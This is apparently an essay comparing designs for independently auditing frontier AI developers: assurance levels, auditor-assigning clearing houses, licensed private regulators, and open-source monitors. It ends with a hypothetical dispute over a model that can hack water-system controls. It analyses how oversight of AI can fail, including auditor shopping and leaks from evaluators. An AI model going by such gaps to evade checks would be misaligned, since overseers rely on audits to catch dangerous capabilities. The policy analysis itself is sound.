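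A written warning creates a real legal risk for directors, who can't easily plead ignorance later. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed shareholders to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, for failing to oversee food safety before a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A company selling shares to the public for the first time can also be liable if its prospectus leaves out an important fact. This should matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to sell shares in 2026.

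However, these laws mainly protect investors, and a developer's share price may hardly move if its model helps someone attack a hospital. The Supreme Court also held in 2024 that silence alone does not break the main federal rule against misleading investors, so a listed company can sometimes keep quiet about a danger if the omission does not make its other statements misleading. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, too late to serve as a warning. Fear of lawsuits could even weaken the auditor's reports, if company lawyers ask for vaguer wording or for bad news by telephone rather than in writing.

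### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a developer could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, or agree to an audit scope that excludes the most serious risks. Two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who would undercut them. Both articles are by people in the audit business, who could gain from rules that kept competitors out, but they are right that the accord leaves these choices to the developer.

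Developers could shop around for a favorable audit even if every auditor were honest. Suppose five firms would each spot a particular danger 90% of the time, independently. A developer that could see all five firms' findings before choosing one would have a 41% chance of finding at least one firm that had missed the danger. If the developer were assigned a firm instead, the chance that this firm had missed the danger would be 10%. Few developers would pay for five full audits, but they could learn a lot about each firm's strictness from its proposed tests.

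There may also be too few good auditors. Illinois law requires an audit of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) says in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the statute describes does not exist. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while traditional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Most developers would need both kinds of specialist. Each extra firm would add to the risk of a leak. For example, someone at one of Anthropic's evaluation contractors helped outsiders gain access to Mythos.

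### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors, either companies or non-profits, use confidential evidence to check developers' safety claims and practices. The evidence would include the inner workings of models, training methods, computing use, and interviews with staff.

Brundage and colleagues' main idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential evidence, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for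 the leading developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

The scale would make the accord much more informative. If each company had to announce the level of its audit, readers could tell a brief review from a deep one. They would also know that no current audit can fully rule out that the developer misled the auditor.

An ordinary annual audit would be little use as an early warning of dangerous capabilities, because an audit can go out of date quickly. KPMG signed off the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank two weeks before the bank failed in March 2023. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor things that change daily.

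The proposal handles secrecy less well. To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few auditors see the most sensitive material, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But an agreement strict enough to reassure the developer could also prevent the auditor from warning anyone else. The board and executives would receive the full report, regulators would see it "in some cases", and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The proposal also includes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but this would help only if it covered warnings to the government.

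Brundage and colleagues would also create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board shows that such a body can work across a whole industry, but it remains exposed to politics. The SEC appoints its members, and the Trump administration gave it new leadership in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The largest accounting firms have since received far better inspection results than the year before. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the results are credible.

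### A clearing house that assigns auditors

The clearing house proposed by the Federation of American Scientists deals most directly with the auditor's conflict of interest. A federal body would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. An auditor that expected its next job to come from the clearing house would have less reason to please the developer. Two of the reforms in the Gujarat pollution trial, assigning auditors and paying them from a central pool, worked in much the same way.

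The opt-in fee is the weak point because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, and the clearing house might mostly examine the companies that least needed it. The government could discourage this by buying models only from developers that took part. Starting with the accord would be easier. It commits the six companies to an external auditor but does not require them to choose the auditor themselves, so they could ask a clearing house to choose without changing the text.

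The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their own expertise, and that Congress should therefore make sure agencies can still oversee private auditors properly. This is a good reason to leave the testing itself to private firms, but the clearing house would also be a federal body. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings could try to influence that auditor's accreditation or give the next important audit to another firm. Assigning auditors by a published lottery would make that harder, although there may be too few qualified firms for a lottery to make much difference.

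The clearing house would need fairly little secret information to run the lottery and manage the fees. The auditors would hold most of the developers' secrets, so rotating them often would increase the risk of leaks.

### Competing private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI developers. Ball later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and is a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Each private body would write its own safety standards and check developers against them. Developers could choose one of these bodies or opt out. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The government would audit the private bodies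 and could revoke their licences.

Ball's case for competition is that nobody yet knows which safety standards are best, and that private bodies can hire specialists and change their rules faster than a government department. Several bodies could try different methods, and a mistake by one would not become the rule for everyone.

Developers might choose the most lenient body. Something similar happened in Europe, where makers of medical devices choose and pay one of several government-approved private bodies to certify their products. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the silicone. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. The EU has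 since required unannounced visits and supervised the certifiers more closely.

Studies of rating agencies suggest that competition can either lower or raise standards. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as the agency Fitch won more business, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. But Neil Doherty and colleagues (2012) found that when Standard & Poor's began to compete with the established agency that rated insurance companies, it set higher standards, and the stronger insurers sought its ratings. Competition may have raised standards there because a strong insurer could use a strict rating to attract customers. An AI developer might seek a strict certificate for the same reason if hospitals and banks insisted on one, but the liability protection that comes with a certificate is equally valuable whether the certifier is strict or lenient.

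The main reply to the worry is that the government can revoke licences. If a lenient body lost its licence, its clients would lose the legal protection that came with its certificates, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. A developer still does better with the lenient body if its gain from choosing that body is greater than the value of the legal protection multiplied by the added chance of revocation. Suppose the lenient body lets a developer gain $1 billion by releasing its model sooner, and the legal protection is worth $5 billion. To remove the advantage of choosing the lenient body, the government would have to be at least 20 percentage points more likely to revoke its licence than a strict body's. That is a demanding standard, especially if the lenient body certified half the industry and revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once.

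The protection from lawsuits removes one reason for a developer to fix a danger that its regulator has not noticed, because victims could no longer sue and the developer would need only to satisfy the regulator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A lenient body that could shield its clients from lawsuits would be a clear example. Governments could limit the damage by protecting a developer only from lawsuits over dangers it had disclosed to the regulator, which would give it a reason to report more.

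### Monitors that need no permission

In June 2026 Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, proposed an international monitor that would rely on open sources and take no money from the AI industry. It would resemble a larger Loss of Control Observatory. Developers could not threaten to withdraw access, because they would not have granted any. A monitor supported from several countries could also keep publishing if one government turned hostile, whereas CAISSI stopped its public reports when a few officials told it to.

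The monitor would be a free public service, and such services can run short of money once an emergency is over, as ProMED did. It can also be hard to say what counts as industry money. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is one of the best-known donors to AI safety work, and he also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The monitor could cap the share of its budget that any one donor provides and ask donors to disclose their holdings. It would have few secrets to leak, but no legislature would oversee it, so it would have to earn trust by publishing its methods and mistakes.

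A government could also subscribe to commercial intelligence providers. This needs no new law or institution, and an agency could start within weeks. A provider that watches criminal forums and its customers' networks might notice people selling ways around a model's safeguards, or an attack moving faster than human hackers could. Developers would not control the provider, though some might be its customers.

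A subscription would give the public little control over the provider. An unhappy government could cancel, but it usually could not demand to see the provider's evidence or order it to investigate a danger that interested nobody else. Subscription terms often restrict whom the buyer may tell, so officials might be unable to pass a warning to local hospitals. The government's requests could also show the provider what officials were worried about, for example if ten of them concerned one model. One subscription would probably also leave large gaps, since the two leading feeds overlapped little in their coverage of the same hackers.

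Neither the international monitor nor a commercial provider could see an unreleased model, a developer's internal test results or its logs of user queries. Both would have missed the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026, because the evidence was inside Anthropic and OpenAI until the companies reported it. Either might have noticed the attack on Hugging Face, but could hardly have identified the model behind it. They are better suited to tracking open-weight models and detecting misuse that has already begun.

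| Design | Who appoints the monitor | Who pays | What it may see | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | What the developer agrees to show | A committee of the developer's board |
| Frontier AI auditing | Usually the developer, on standard terms | Usually the developer, until someone finds a better method | Confidential models, records and staff, with more at higher levels | Board and executives; sometimes regulators; a summary for the public |
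| Evaluation clearing house | Clearing house | Developers that opt in | Those developers' systems | The clearing house, as the auditors' overseer |
| Private governance bodies | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | What the body requires for a certificate | The developer, and the government when it inspects the body |
| International open-source monitor | Its founders | Donors outside the industry | Public evidence | Anyone |
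| Government subscription | The agency that buys it | All the provider's customers | Public sources, criminal forums, customers' networks | Paying customers |

### A disputed finding in January 2027

Suppose a developer hires an external auditor under the accord by 31 December. On 19 January 2027, the auditor's testers find that a model the developer plans to release in two weeks can break into a copy of a water company's control system without human help. The developer disputes the finding because the testers gave the model the system's design documents, which it says an ordinary attacker would not have. The auditor replies that such documents often leak, and both may be sincere.

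Under the accord, the auditor would take the finding to the developer's board committee. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problem, but it could accept the managers' view that there was no problem. The committee might not have met by then, since the companies only aim to hold the first meetings by 31 January. The company could meanwhile release the model on schedule, or ask a second auditor for an opinion.

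The auditor could resign, but a confidentiality clause would probably stop it from saying why. The task force might never hear of the dispute, because nobody has attacked a real water company and the developer could say it had no incident to report. The government might find the capability in its own tests. Curi reports that the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews have already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the government didn't find the capability, it would depend on the developer to raise the matter.

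US accounting auditors have a way out of this position. If an auditor finds serious illegality and tells the board that managers have failed to act, the company has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, whether or not it resigns. The accord borrows the outside auditor and the board committee from corporate accounting but leaves out this rule.

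Under the clearing house, the developer could not have picked a lenient auditor or fired this one over its finding. The clearing house could assign a second accredited auditor to repeat the test, with the documents and without them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first auditor is right about the danger. Suppose also that the second auditor detects a real danger 80% of the time and reports a danger 10% of the time when there is none. The chance that the danger is real then rises to 89% if the second auditor confirms the finding and falls to 18% if it finds nothing.

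A second opinion would be less reassuring if the developer had paid for it. If the developer chose a firm that finds real dangers only 40% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time, a clean result would leave a 39% chance that the danger was real. Even an 18% chance could justify a delay, because missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

Having the clearing house assign a neutral second auditor makes the finding more believable, but somebody must also have the power to postpone the release during the second audit, which could take weeks. The clearing house would also have no part in the dispute if the developer had never opted in.

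The six companies could fix part of this themselves before 31 December. Each could give its auditor a contractual right to report any serious disputed finding to CAISSI within 72 hours, and promise not to release the model until CAISSI had replied or a fixed period, such as 30 days, had passed. CAISSI would still need staff who could judge whether the auditor or the company was right.
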